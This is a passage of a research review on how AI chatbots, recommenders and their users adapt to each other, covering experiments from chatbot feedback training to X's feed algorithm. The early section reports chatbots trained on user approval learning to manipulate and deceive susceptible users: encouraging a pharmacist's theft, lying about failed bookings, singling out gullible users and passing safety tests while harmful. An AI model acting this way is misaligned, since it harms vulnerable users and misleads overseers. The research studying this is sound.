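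| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree with even extreme views |

The original chatbot behaved well in almost all of these conversations. Harmful answers appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling habit, was thinking of taking medicine from work and selling it. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her on how to avoid notice. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

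The chatbot mostly exploits weaknesses its users already have, within one or two exchanges, rather than shifting their preferences as theory describes. Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" to distinguish it from deeper and more lasting changes to people. They also tried training on conversations of up to ten turns, where theory would predict more influence, but the training was too unstable to produce much more harm than training on short conversations did. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that chatbots learn to exploit people than that they learn to change them.

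#### Singling out susceptible users

Many people who ask a therapist for help would rather hear a hard truth than encouragement to relapse. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. "Gameable" users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, while the rest rewarded good advice. The chatbot received a short profile of each user, which for gameable users included hints that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot.

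Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while treating the rest appropriately. Giving everyone harmful advice would have lost far more approval than it gained, so the chatbot got the most approval by telling the two groups apart.

The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even without the hint about gullibility. In a follow-up in which half the users were gameable, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others, and the chatbot learned the behaviour faster than it had with the original hint. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made it behave more cautiously.

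In another version, the two groups started with identical profiles and messages, so the chatbot could distinguish them only through the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of conversations with other users. A chatbot that targets gameable users can therefore also harm many users who would never have rewarded the harmful behaviour.

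#### Remedies that failed or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into each round of training. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only a little, even when these examples made up 75 per cent of the data. But the chatbot did better on public safety tests, so the remedy made a harmful model look safer.

Those tests were poor at detecting misbehaviour to begin with. Training on gameable ratings often left scores for flattery and toxic language unchanged, and when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original. A general test contains few conversations like those with susceptible users, so the chatbot has little occasion to misbehave.

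The second remedy used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version tried worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned instead to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. This was harder for the filter to recognise as harmful, and probably would be for a user too.

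In the therapy and political settings, the filter detected most of the harmful answers, but the chatbot still became harmful. The conversations that passed the filter were borderline cases, and training on the best-rated of these pushed the chatbot towards harmful answers.

The researchers also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. In that reasoning, it almost always defended harmful advice as good for the user, and it quite often proposed deceiving users for the users' own benefit. Written reasoning doesn't necessarily reflect what produces an answer, so this isn't firm evidence that the chatbot intended to manipulate users.

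Williams and colleagues accept that parts of their set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. They argue that the results still matter if even a few real users reward harmful answers, because a model can learn during training to single those users out. This is a reasonable defence of the mechanism, although they tested small minorities of such users only in the therapy setting, and it does not show how often real training would produce such behaviour.

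### Documents rewritten to please a ranking

Publishers also adapt to AI systems, and some website owners now rewrite their pages so that AI search tools will cite them. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulates 20 rounds of this rewriting across a whole population of documents while the ranking system stays the same.

They used six domains, with 20 queries in each and five to ten documents competing for each query. Each round had three steps:

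1. A language model ranked the documents for each query.
2. A statistical model compared the top tenth with the rest on 25 features, such as word count and the number of citations, and picked the five that best separated them.
3. A second language model rewrote about 29 per cent of the lower-ranked documents to bring those five features closer to the winners' average.

Every five rounds, a third language model scored the documents for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. Gao and colleagues calculated the correlation between a document's quality and how closely it resembled the winners on the five chosen features. A correlation near zero means that resembling the winners barely predicts quality. The table shows each measure before the first round and after the last.

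| Domain | Correlation with quality | Average quality (1 to 5) | Similarity between documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 → 0.063 | 3.51 → 3.62 | 0.731 → 0.720 |
| Video games | 0.129 → 0.062 | 2.27 → 2.23 | 0.334 → 0.348 |
| Books | 0.022 → 0.004 | 3.02 → 2.84 | 0.406 → 0.419 |
| Web | 0.202 → 0.095 | 2.91 → 2.83 | 0.513 → 0.517 |
| News | 0.164 → 0.060 | 2.20 → 2.19 | 0.517 → 0.524 |
| Debate | 0.104 → 0.039 | 3.03 → 3.03 | 0.626 → 0.628 |

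The correlation fell in all six domains, which is a Goodhart effect, but it was weak from the start and didn't fall steadily. In News, for example, it was higher after 15 rounds (0.191) than at the start. Quality changed little in most domains, though it rose in Retail and fell in Books. Documents became slightly more alike in five domains and slightly less alike in Retail, so there was little of the "homogenization" that the H in CHASE stands for.

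The simulated publishers mostly gamed the ranking, since they changed their documents' features while quality stayed about the same. They could do little else, because the rewriting model had instructions to keep every factual claim and invent nothing. Real publishers could also respond by doing more research, but this simulation can't show how many would.

Gao and colleagues ran a control with random targets to check whether any repeated rewriting would have had the same effect. The correlation changed by +0.001 in Retail, +0.014 in Debate and −0.036 in News, compared with −0.047, −0.065 and −0.104 in the main runs. This supports their explanation that rewriting to rank higher weakened the correlation. The Debate comparison is less convincing because the control started with a correlation of only 0.009, so there was almost no correlation to weaken. The 25 features may also miss things that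 affect both ranking and quality.

### Users who resist

Adaptation can also protect people. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) modelled "reactive" users, who click less when they notice their opinions drifting. An opinion is a number from −1 to 1. When users click on a recommendation, their next opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, their friends' opinions and the recommended content. When they don't click, the content has no direct effect. Each time a reactive user's opinion is further from their original opinion than they will tolerate, they cut their probability of clicking by a fixed proportion.

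Suppose everyone's opinion starts at −1, the platform always recommends content at 1, and the three weights are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. People who always click end up at about 0.11. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh proved that if constant clicking would push a reactive user past their limit, that user's probability of clicking eventually falls to zero. In this example, the reactive user's opinion settles at about −0.78. It doesn't return all the way to −1 because their friends still click and influence them.

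Users who resist give up content they might have enjoyed, and the platform loses clicks. Resisting is still worthwhile for users who care enough about keeping their original opinion. The conflict is smaller if the platform experiments with different recommendations, because it may find content closer to the user's views.

The model assumes that people notice when their opinions have drifted. That is plausible for a political view they remember holding, but less so for a taste that developed slowly. The model also treats every move away from the original opinion as a loss, so a reactive user would avoid an article that changed their mind with good evidence.

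### Assumptions tested on real people

The results depend on several assumptions about people, and only some have support from studies of real people:

- **Seeing content changes what people want.** Krueger and colleagues relied on experiments in which people found fake news more believable after seeing it before, and inferred that their interest in it would grow too. Kasirzadeh and Evans cited a 2018 experiment on Twitter, led by the sociologist Christopher Bail, in which people followed accounts that shared opposing political views. Republicans became clearly more conservative, but the change among Democrats was not statistically significant, whereas the simulation polarises both sides. Carroll and colleagues took their rule from economic theory and didn't test it on people.
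- **People give high ratings to answers that mislead or harm them.** Williams and colleagues point to a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught language models to convince real evaluators that wrong answers were right. OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train a version of GPT-4o that it withdrew in 2025 for excessive flattery. Neither case tests whether a chatbot would single out susceptible people, and Williams and colleagues say that an experiment on real users would be costly and might be unethical.
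- **A language model can judge quality as people would.** Three people rated 60 of the documents in the CHASE study, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the language model's. This is moderate agreement, on a small sample.
- **People notice that a system is influencing them and resist.** Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite surveys in which users report changing their behaviour in response to recommendation algorithms. People who do this know that the algorithm is watching them, but they may still not notice a change in their own opinions.

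## Experiments on whether people adapt to being modelled

Simulated users adapt because a researcher programmed them to. To find out whether real people also adapt, a researcher can show everyone the same material and vary only what they are told about the system watching them. If the researcher assigns people to groups at random, any consistent difference in behaviour between the groups must come from what they were told.

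### Listeners who plan for the next song

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player to test whether people adapt to being modelled. They recruited 750 people online and analysed 657, leaving out those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or gave extreme results. Each person had two five-minute listening sessions and could like, dislike, skip, pause or rewind songs. The player chose songs at random, so listeners' actions did not affect which songs came next.

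The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend new music to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they also told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. A control group was told only to behave as they would on Spotify or a similar service.

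People told that likes counted rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those told that listening time counted. Cen and colleagues give the ratio as 1.9, although dividing these averages gives about 1.8. Relative to the control group, the message about likes increased the number of ratings by 2.9, and the message about listening time reduced it by 3.0.

The promise of recommendations also led to 3.6 more likes and dislikes, 3.0 more skips within the first five seconds of a song, and 6.9 more clicks on other controls such as pause. People who expected recommendations spent less time on each song, as if they were giving up some listening to give the algorithm more information.

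Participants sometimes do what they think researchers want (an experimenter demand effect), and telling people that likes matter comes close to asking for likes. Cen and colleagues argue that demand can't explain everything they found. People gave fewer likes after a message about listening time that didn't mention likes, and those who expected recommendations used the pause and rewind buttons more, though no message mentioned those buttons. Participants under 35 responded to the promise of recommendations largely by skipping, while older ones mostly rated songs and clicked on controls, a difference that wanting to please the researchers wouldn't obviously produce.

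These arguments are more convincing for the promise of recommendations than for the messages about the algorithm. If people used likes to get better recommendations, the message about likes should have had the most effect on those who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence of this. People who expected none may have responded to the message because of habits from Spotify, as the researchers suggest, or because they took it as a hint about how to behave. The effect of the promise is better evidence that people plan ahead, though the promise could also have made some people take the task more seriously.

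### Why clicks don't simply reveal taste

Recommenders usually treat a click as a reaction to the item alone. Cen and colleagues contrast a naive user, who does whatever is most enjoyable now, with a strategic user, who also considers what the algorithm will show next.

Suppose a viewer would get 1 point of enjoyment from a cat video. She believes that clicking on it will fill her next ten recommendations with cat videos worth 0.2 points each, and that ignoring it will bring a mix of videos worth 0.5 points each. Clicking is worth 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3 points and ignoring it is worth 10 × 0.5 = 5, so she ignores a video she wants to watch, and the platform records a lack of interest. If she believed that the platform counted only likes, she would watch the video without pressing the like button. With the same taste, she leaves a different record depending on what she believes the platform counts.

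This makes it hard to compare algorithms by counting the clicks on each one. If a company tests a new ranking and gets more likes, that could mean users prefer the new feed, or that they like it less and are pressing the button more often to correct it. Lucas's objection to economic models applies, because the old relationship between taste and clicks depended on what people expected the old algorithm to do.

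Unlike the loan applicants in the theory of strategic classification, many of these users want the system to judge them correctly. After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever tried to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. During the study, one participant had "liked" a song they hated because they wanted to hear similar bands. Some kept several YouTube accounts or used private browsing so that a stray search wouldn't affect their recommendations. Another participant "liked" things they disliked so that YouTube couldn't work out what they wanted.

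About 47 per cent of participants described definite behaviour of this kind, 28 per cent described none, and the remaining answers were unclear. The 47 per cent figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and its estimates had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of the behaviour, which may have prompted people to report it.

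### Choices that train an AI

People also adapt when they have nothing to gain personally. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything, so someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

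The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI to make proposals. They ran five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people and payouts of $1 to $6, according to WashU, the researchers' university. People who thought they were training the AI held out for fairer splits, whether or not they could benefit from the training. An earlier paper from the same project, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, reports that these participants gave up earnings by accepting fewer unfair offers.

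An AI trained on these choices would overestimate how often people reject unfair offers in ordinary play. This may be good training for an AI that makes proposals, but it would mislead a developer who wanted to predict what people normally do.

Treiman and colleagues later invited participants to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained the AI before kept up their changed behaviour, which the researchers interpret as a habit. Training the AI had therefore affected how people behaved afterwards, as well as the data they produced for it. This would be a preference shift if they had come to care more about fairness, but they may only have been repeating a routine.

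The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives. In WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool says that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that people "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". The experiments are good evidence that people behaved differently, but they don't show that people did so to influence what the AI learned.

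### Candidates who guess what an AI wants

Job applicants have a clearer motive to adapt, but they often have to guess what the assessor is looking for. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) report 12 studies with 13,342 participants. They found that people present themselves as more analytical when they think an AI is assessing them.

For a pilot study, the researchers advertised two versions of an event-planning job on the freelancing site Upwork. The versions differed only in whether an AI or a person would assess the applications. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical). The average was 4.41 for the AI version and 4.02 for the human one. These were real applicants, but the researchers couldn't guarantee that the two groups were alike. They also asked applicants to describe themselves "to convince"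 the assessor, which encouraged them to tailor their answers.

Goergen and colleagues found a similar result in a controlled experiment. They asked 513 people to imagine applying to a college and randomly told them that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. On a seven-point scale, people who expected an AI scored 6.00 for an analytical approach, compared with 5.59 for those who expected a person. For an intuitive approach, the scores were 4.20 and 4.82. People also thought the AI would put more emphasis on analytical qualities. This belief statistically accounted for about 0.3 of the 0.4-point difference in analytical scores, although the researchers only measured the belief and did not randomize it.

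In another study, people who expected an AI to assess them described themselves as more analytical than people who had no assessor. When participants described themselves again at least four days later, those who switched from a human assessor to an AI gave more analytical answers than before, and those who switched from an AI to a human gave less analytical ones. A person's way of thinking is unlikely to change with the assessor, so most of this is probably gaming. But the participants were guessing what the AI would favour, and an applicant who hides their intuition could lose a job if the AI was selecting for intuitive people.

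The shifts are small, and they would distort a ranking only if some candidates shifted more than others. In a representative sample of 1,166 Americans, the effect was stronger among younger people. But Goergen and colleagues tested many personal characteristics and only age had a statistically significant influence, so this result could be due to chance.

### A decision rule that expects gaming

If people adapt to a rule, its designer can try to predict how and build that prediction into the rule. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya. Many lenders there use data from people's phones to decide who gets a small loan, and borrowers have learned to exploit this. The paper cites a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for several months and then took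 $30,000 in a day.

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to what it recorded.

#### Measuring how easily people change

In some weeks the payment didn't depend on how people used their phones, and in others the app rewarded one randomly chosen behaviour, for example by paying 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. A reward of one cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week. A reward of one cent for each person they called during working hours increased the number of people they called by only about 0.5. Many of the individual estimates are imprecise, but together they clearly show that people did more of what the app paid for.

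Björkegren and colleagues assumed that changing a behaviour by d units costs a person the equivalent of ½ × c × d² cents, where c is higher for behaviours that are harder to change. Under this assumption, someone who earns b cents per unit will change the behaviour by b ÷ c units. For texts sent, c was about 0.035, so a reward of one cent per text should produce about 29 extra texts. For calls made, c was 0.48, so a reward of one cent per call should produce about two extra calls.

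An online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) lists c for more than 60 behaviours. Texts sent were the easiest to change. The share of time people spent within half a kilometre of the research office was the hardest, with a c of about 184 billion.

People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy as someone at the 10th. As with the coached university applicants, these differences cause much of the loss of accuracy.

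#### Building the two rules

Suppose the rule pays a + b × x, where x is the number of texts someone sends, and y is the payment their true income would justify. A standard method uses data from weeks without rewards to choose the a and b that minimise the average of (y − a − bx)². The gaming-aware method replaces x with x + b ÷ c, the number of texts people would send once the rule rewarded them, where c measures how hard it is to change that number. A larger b gives people more reason to change their texting, so the method tends to put less weight on behaviours that are easy to change.

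The two methods produced these rules for paying people according to their income, with amounts in US cents on top of a fixed payment of about $3:

| Behaviour | Standard rule | Gaming-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each call made | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Each text sent | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Each text received | +0.07 | 0 |
| Each text sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.12 |

The gaming-aware rule kept most of the weight on calls but cut the weight on texts sent by almost three quarters.

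#### Testing them

In the final stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it predicted that they had a high income, were intelligent or had some other characteristic. It showed some people the formula and a calculator for their earnings, and told others only which characteristic it was predicting. The researchers then measured how far each payment was from the amount the person's true characteristic justified. The table gives the typical error across all characteristics.

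| Condition | Standard rule | Gaming-aware rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behaviour | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The gaming-aware rule was slightly worse when people had no reason to game it, but its error was 11 per cent lower when they knew the formula. The difference is statistically significant across all characteristics together, but not for income alone.

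Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23 per cent. If a lender replaced a secret standard rule with a disclosed gaming-aware one, error would rise by only 9.3 per cent. An earlier version of the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight's *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), put this increase at about 8 per cent. "Proof" in the title has since been changed to "robust".

This is the best evidence so far that designers can reduce the damage from gaming by planning for it, but the benefit was smaller than the researchers' model predicted. The predicted error for the disclosed standard rule was $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64. People apparently did less damage to a formula with several parts than their responses to simple rewards had suggested.

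Both rules were also poor predictors to begin with. Phone use explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income or intelligence, so most of the error did not come from gaming. The method also treats every change in behaviour as gaming. This is reasonable for phone calls, since making more of them doesn't make anyone richer, but not for paying off debts.

#### Secrecy, retraining and cheaper estimates

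Keeping the formula secret worked fairly well in this experiment. When people could see the formula, 75 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction that paid more, compared with only 39 per cent when it was hidden. Like Goergen's job candidates, people who couldn't see the formula often guessed wrong. But they had only a week for each challenge, whereas the fraudster in the Bloomberg story spent months working out the lender's rule.

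Lenders could also keep retraining a standard model as people adapt. When Björkegren and colleagues simulated this, the retrained model performed almost as well as the gaming-aware one after about four rounds, then got worse. When predicting intelligence, it eventually did worse than if nobody had retrained it.

Experiments to measure how hard each behaviour is to change are expensive, so the researchers also asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to rewards. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty. In simulations, a rule based on them still did substantially better than the standard rule for income, and about the same for intelligence.

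### Does adapting get users what they want?

Cen and colleagues didn't test whether people who planned ahead got better music. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues used accounts they controlled to test how TikTok's main feed responds to users' signals (*When ‘For You’ Isn’t for You*, 2026). The feed responded to direct feedback and to indirect signals such as how long an account watched a video. Marking a video "Not Interested" was the most effective form of direct negative feedback, but TikTok had placed this option where users might not easily find it.

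Once accounts stopped signalling a lack of interest in a topic, it often came to dominate their feeds again. A user who wants to avoid a topic may therefore have to keep rejecting it. Because researchers operated the accounts, the study shows how the feed reacts but not how many people would keep doing so.

Users can also try to change what other people see. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. Some book lovers on TikTok, for example, have organised to promote authors from marginalised groups, whose work they believe the algorithm suppresses.

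Fedorova and colleagues modelled a recommender that finds shared patterns in users' ratings and drops the weakest. Suppose 100 readers rate a popular book 1 and a niche book 0, while nine readers do the reverse. In this simple case, each pattern's strength is the square root of the number of readers who share it, so the strengths are 10 and 3. A recommender that keeps only patterns stronger than 4 will drop the nine readers' pattern and offer them the popular book.

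If 20 of the majority then rate the niche book 0.9, the weaker pattern's strength rises to about 4.6, so the recommender keeps the pattern and offers the niche book to the nine readers who want it. A rating of 0.5 would raise the strength only to about 3.6, too low for the recommender to keep the pattern. A rating above 1 would make the recommender offer the niche book to the 20 as well, although they prefer the popular one. The campaign therefore works only if its members exaggerate by the right amount. Fedorova and colleagues say this requires them to share information and coordinate.

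They also tested the idea on records from the book site Goodreads. They trained a small language model to recommend books, then retrained it on data in which 80 per cent of readers who mainly liked popular books had added niche ones. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, with very little effect on overall accuracy. But no one asked real readers to do this, and few campaigns could recruit that large a share of a site's mainstream users.

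These readers misreport their tastes, which makes the recommendations more accurate. The platform may also benefit, because the campaign's extra ratings raise engagement. A company that judged its feed by engagement could mistake a protest against the algorithm for user satisfaction.

### Larger stakes and longer use

Most participants in these experiments had little to gain. The Kenyan study came closest to a real lending decision, with average payouts of about $3 to $4 a week in the final stage when people knew the formula. These payouts were similar in size to a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, but participants could keep the money.

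Larger rewards would probably lead to more gaming, but nobody knows how much. By the b ÷ c formula, a reward of ten cents per text would produce about 290 extra texts a week. Björkegren and colleagues found that behaviour changed roughly in proportion to the reward, but only for the amounts they tested. With more money at stake, people might buy extra SIM cards or pay someone to send the texts, which would make gaming easier than the experiment suggested. But real lenders can investigate and punish fraud, whereas the researchers openly invited people to earn more by changing their behaviour.

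Cen's participants also learned how the algorithm supposedly worked from a sentence on the screen, while users of a real platform have to work it out from their own feeds and may get it wrong. Two five-minute sessions are also too short to show how people's behaviour and tastes change over months. Some users might become better at steering their recommendations, and others might stop trying. A user who keeps liking songs to steer their recommendations will also hear more songs of that kind, and may come to enjoy them.

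## Experiments and audits on live feeds and chatbots

Researchers study real feeds in two main ways. In an audit, they record what a feed selects and compare it with another selection of posts. In a field experiment, they randomly assign users to different feeds and track them for days or months. Browser extensions have made both easier, because they let researchers copy or rearrange what appears on a user's screen without the company's permission.

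Engagement here means recorded use, such as clicks, replies, likes and time spent. Whether optimising it gives people what they want is a separate question from whether it changes them. A feed could serve someone badly for years without changing any of their opinions, or change their politics while showing them exactly what they asked for.

### Do people want what the feed selects?

A feed may be full of angry posts because the algorithm promotes them or because the user follows angry people. To tell these apart, researchers often compare the feed with a chronological one, which shows the newest posts from the accounts the user follows. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues made this comparison for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that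 Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten newest from followed accounts. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the chronological one in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely ratings vary. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.2 SD means that a random tweet from one feed outscores a random tweet from the other about 56 per cent of the time.

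| Rating | Algorithm compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, people said they slightly preferred the tweets Twitter's algorithm chose, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. The company's own tests had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform. The revealed preference for the algorithm's feed was therefore much clearer than the stated one, and for political tweets the two conflicted.

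Milli and colleagues then ranked the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated by how much the person wanted to see them, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's engagement-based feed, and it made readers happier. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The new feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly from those produced by Twitter's feed.

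Ranking by stated preference may therefore give people a calmer feed that agrees with them more. But the test was limited, because Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of the 20 tweets in the pool. Readers might welcome polite tweets from opponents if the pool contained more of them. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, instead of at random, they greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side.

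The audit also captured a single moment. People tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, so its earlier selections partly shape the chronological feed too. The comparison may therefore understate the algorithm's long-term effect.

The 2023 experiment *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt that their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. A company that counted only choices would still have picked the first kind.

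### The values people hold and the posts they reply to

Milli and colleagues asked people about individual tweets. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked more broadly whether the posts that X (formerly Twitter) promotes express the values its users say they hold. The 715 American participants, all X users, said how much each of 19 values mattered to them. The list, drawn up by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, includes caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model scored the values expressed in posts. The researchers then worked out which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the "For You" feed, which X's algorithm selects.

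They summarised the match with a rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the 19 values. It is 1 if the orderings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The values in posts from accounts people followed had a correlation of 0.30 with their own, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The values that the algorithm amplified had a weak negative correlation of −0.15, so it slightly favoured values that people ranked lower.

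To explain this, Epstein and colleagues looked at what participants did in the 24 hours after the feeds were collected.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values amplified by the algorithm | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but they replied to a much more mixed set. Earlier research had found that people sometimes reply to confront views they oppose. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the recorded reactions, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If nothing else counted, a post with a 2 per cent chance of an angry reply would score 27 × 0.02 = 0.54 and rank above a post with a 50 per cent chance of a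 like, which would score 0.50. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop in which a Democrat replies to an infuriating post, the algorithm shows them more posts like it, and they reply again.

There is much less evidence for the loop than for the mismatch. The researchers had 961 reactions from 149 people, which implies only about 65 replies. They recorded the values in the posts people replied to but did not test whether replying changes what the algorithm shows next, which they say future work must do. Part of the partisan gap may also have a simpler explanation. The researchers found that popular posts across X expressed values closer to those of Republicans, so an algorithm that promoted popular posts would suit Republicans better even if nobody replied in anger.

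The gap between the parties appeared again when the researchers repeated the study. The correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and slightly positive, at 0.04, for Republicans. The claim that X's feed runs against its users' values is therefore fairly well supported for Democrats and doubtful for Republicans. Stanford's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, a university news article about the study, overstates the findings when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, because likes and reposts clearly went to posts that matched people's values.

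People don't necessarily want a feed that mirrors their values. Someone who cares deeply about tradition may open X for football and jokes. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) let 47 people choose how much of each of Schwartz's values they wanted in their feed. The average correlation between their choices and the values they held was 0.39. That is a clear link, but a questionnaire about people's values could still miss much of what they want from a feed.

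### Does a feed change its users?

In the largest early tests, run during the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to change the Facebook and Instagram feeds of randomly chosen users. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists four such changes: restoring a chronological feed, reducing reshared posts, showing fewer posts from like-minded sources and removing political adverts. None had a detectable effect on polarisation or the other political attitudes measured. The chronological feed substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced how much they used the platforms, so its lack of effect on attitudes can't be explained by the change being too small to notice.

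These results are strong evidence against the view that an engagement-based feed must be driving its current users apart. But the chronological test only shows what happens when people who already use the algorithmic feed stop using it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested what happens when people who don't use the algorithmic feed start using it.

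In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between the algorithmic "For You" feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned them to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the study. Roughly 85 per cent said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

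The table gives percentages at the end of the study. The first two columns cover people who began on the chronological feed, and the last two cover people who began on the algorithmic one.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Chose Republican policy priorities (average share) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
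| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

All the differences between the first two columns are statistically significant, but none between the last two are. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off moved them by only 0.02 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed, but the sample was too small to test this difference reliably.

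Conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent of the algorithmic feed and 14.6 per cent of the chronological one, while the share of liberal posts was nearly the same in both. The algorithmic feed had a smaller share of posts from news organisations (11.3 per cent, compared with 26.7) and a larger share from political activists (27.3 per cent, compared with 21.5). Gauthier and colleagues can't say which of these differences changed people's opinions, because the algorithm introduced them all at once.

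#### What did not change

In the experiment, switching the algorithm on or off also had no detectable effect on whether people considered themselves Democrats or Republicans, or on affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other). The combined estimate for switching it on was −0.004 SD, and the reported figures imply a margin of error of about 0.04 SD either way, so an effect on polarisation as large as the one on opinions is very unlikely, at least over seven weeks.

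Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on wellbeing either, which they measured by asking about life satisfaction. Switching the algorithm on worsened wellbeing by an estimated 0.03 SD, with a margin of error from a slight improvement to a worsening of about 0.10 SD, which is nearly as large as the effect on political opinions. This result is less conclusive because it rules out a large loss of wellbeing over seven weeks but not a small one.

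So the algorithm changed some people's views on current news but not their party loyalty or their dislike of the other party. In this report's terms, the change in policy priorities is a preference shift. The experiment doesn't show that X profited from this shift. People used X more with the algorithm on, but that may have been because they found the posts more engaging, and nothing in the experiment suggests that becoming more conservative made a person more valuable to X.

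### What a switch-off test can miss

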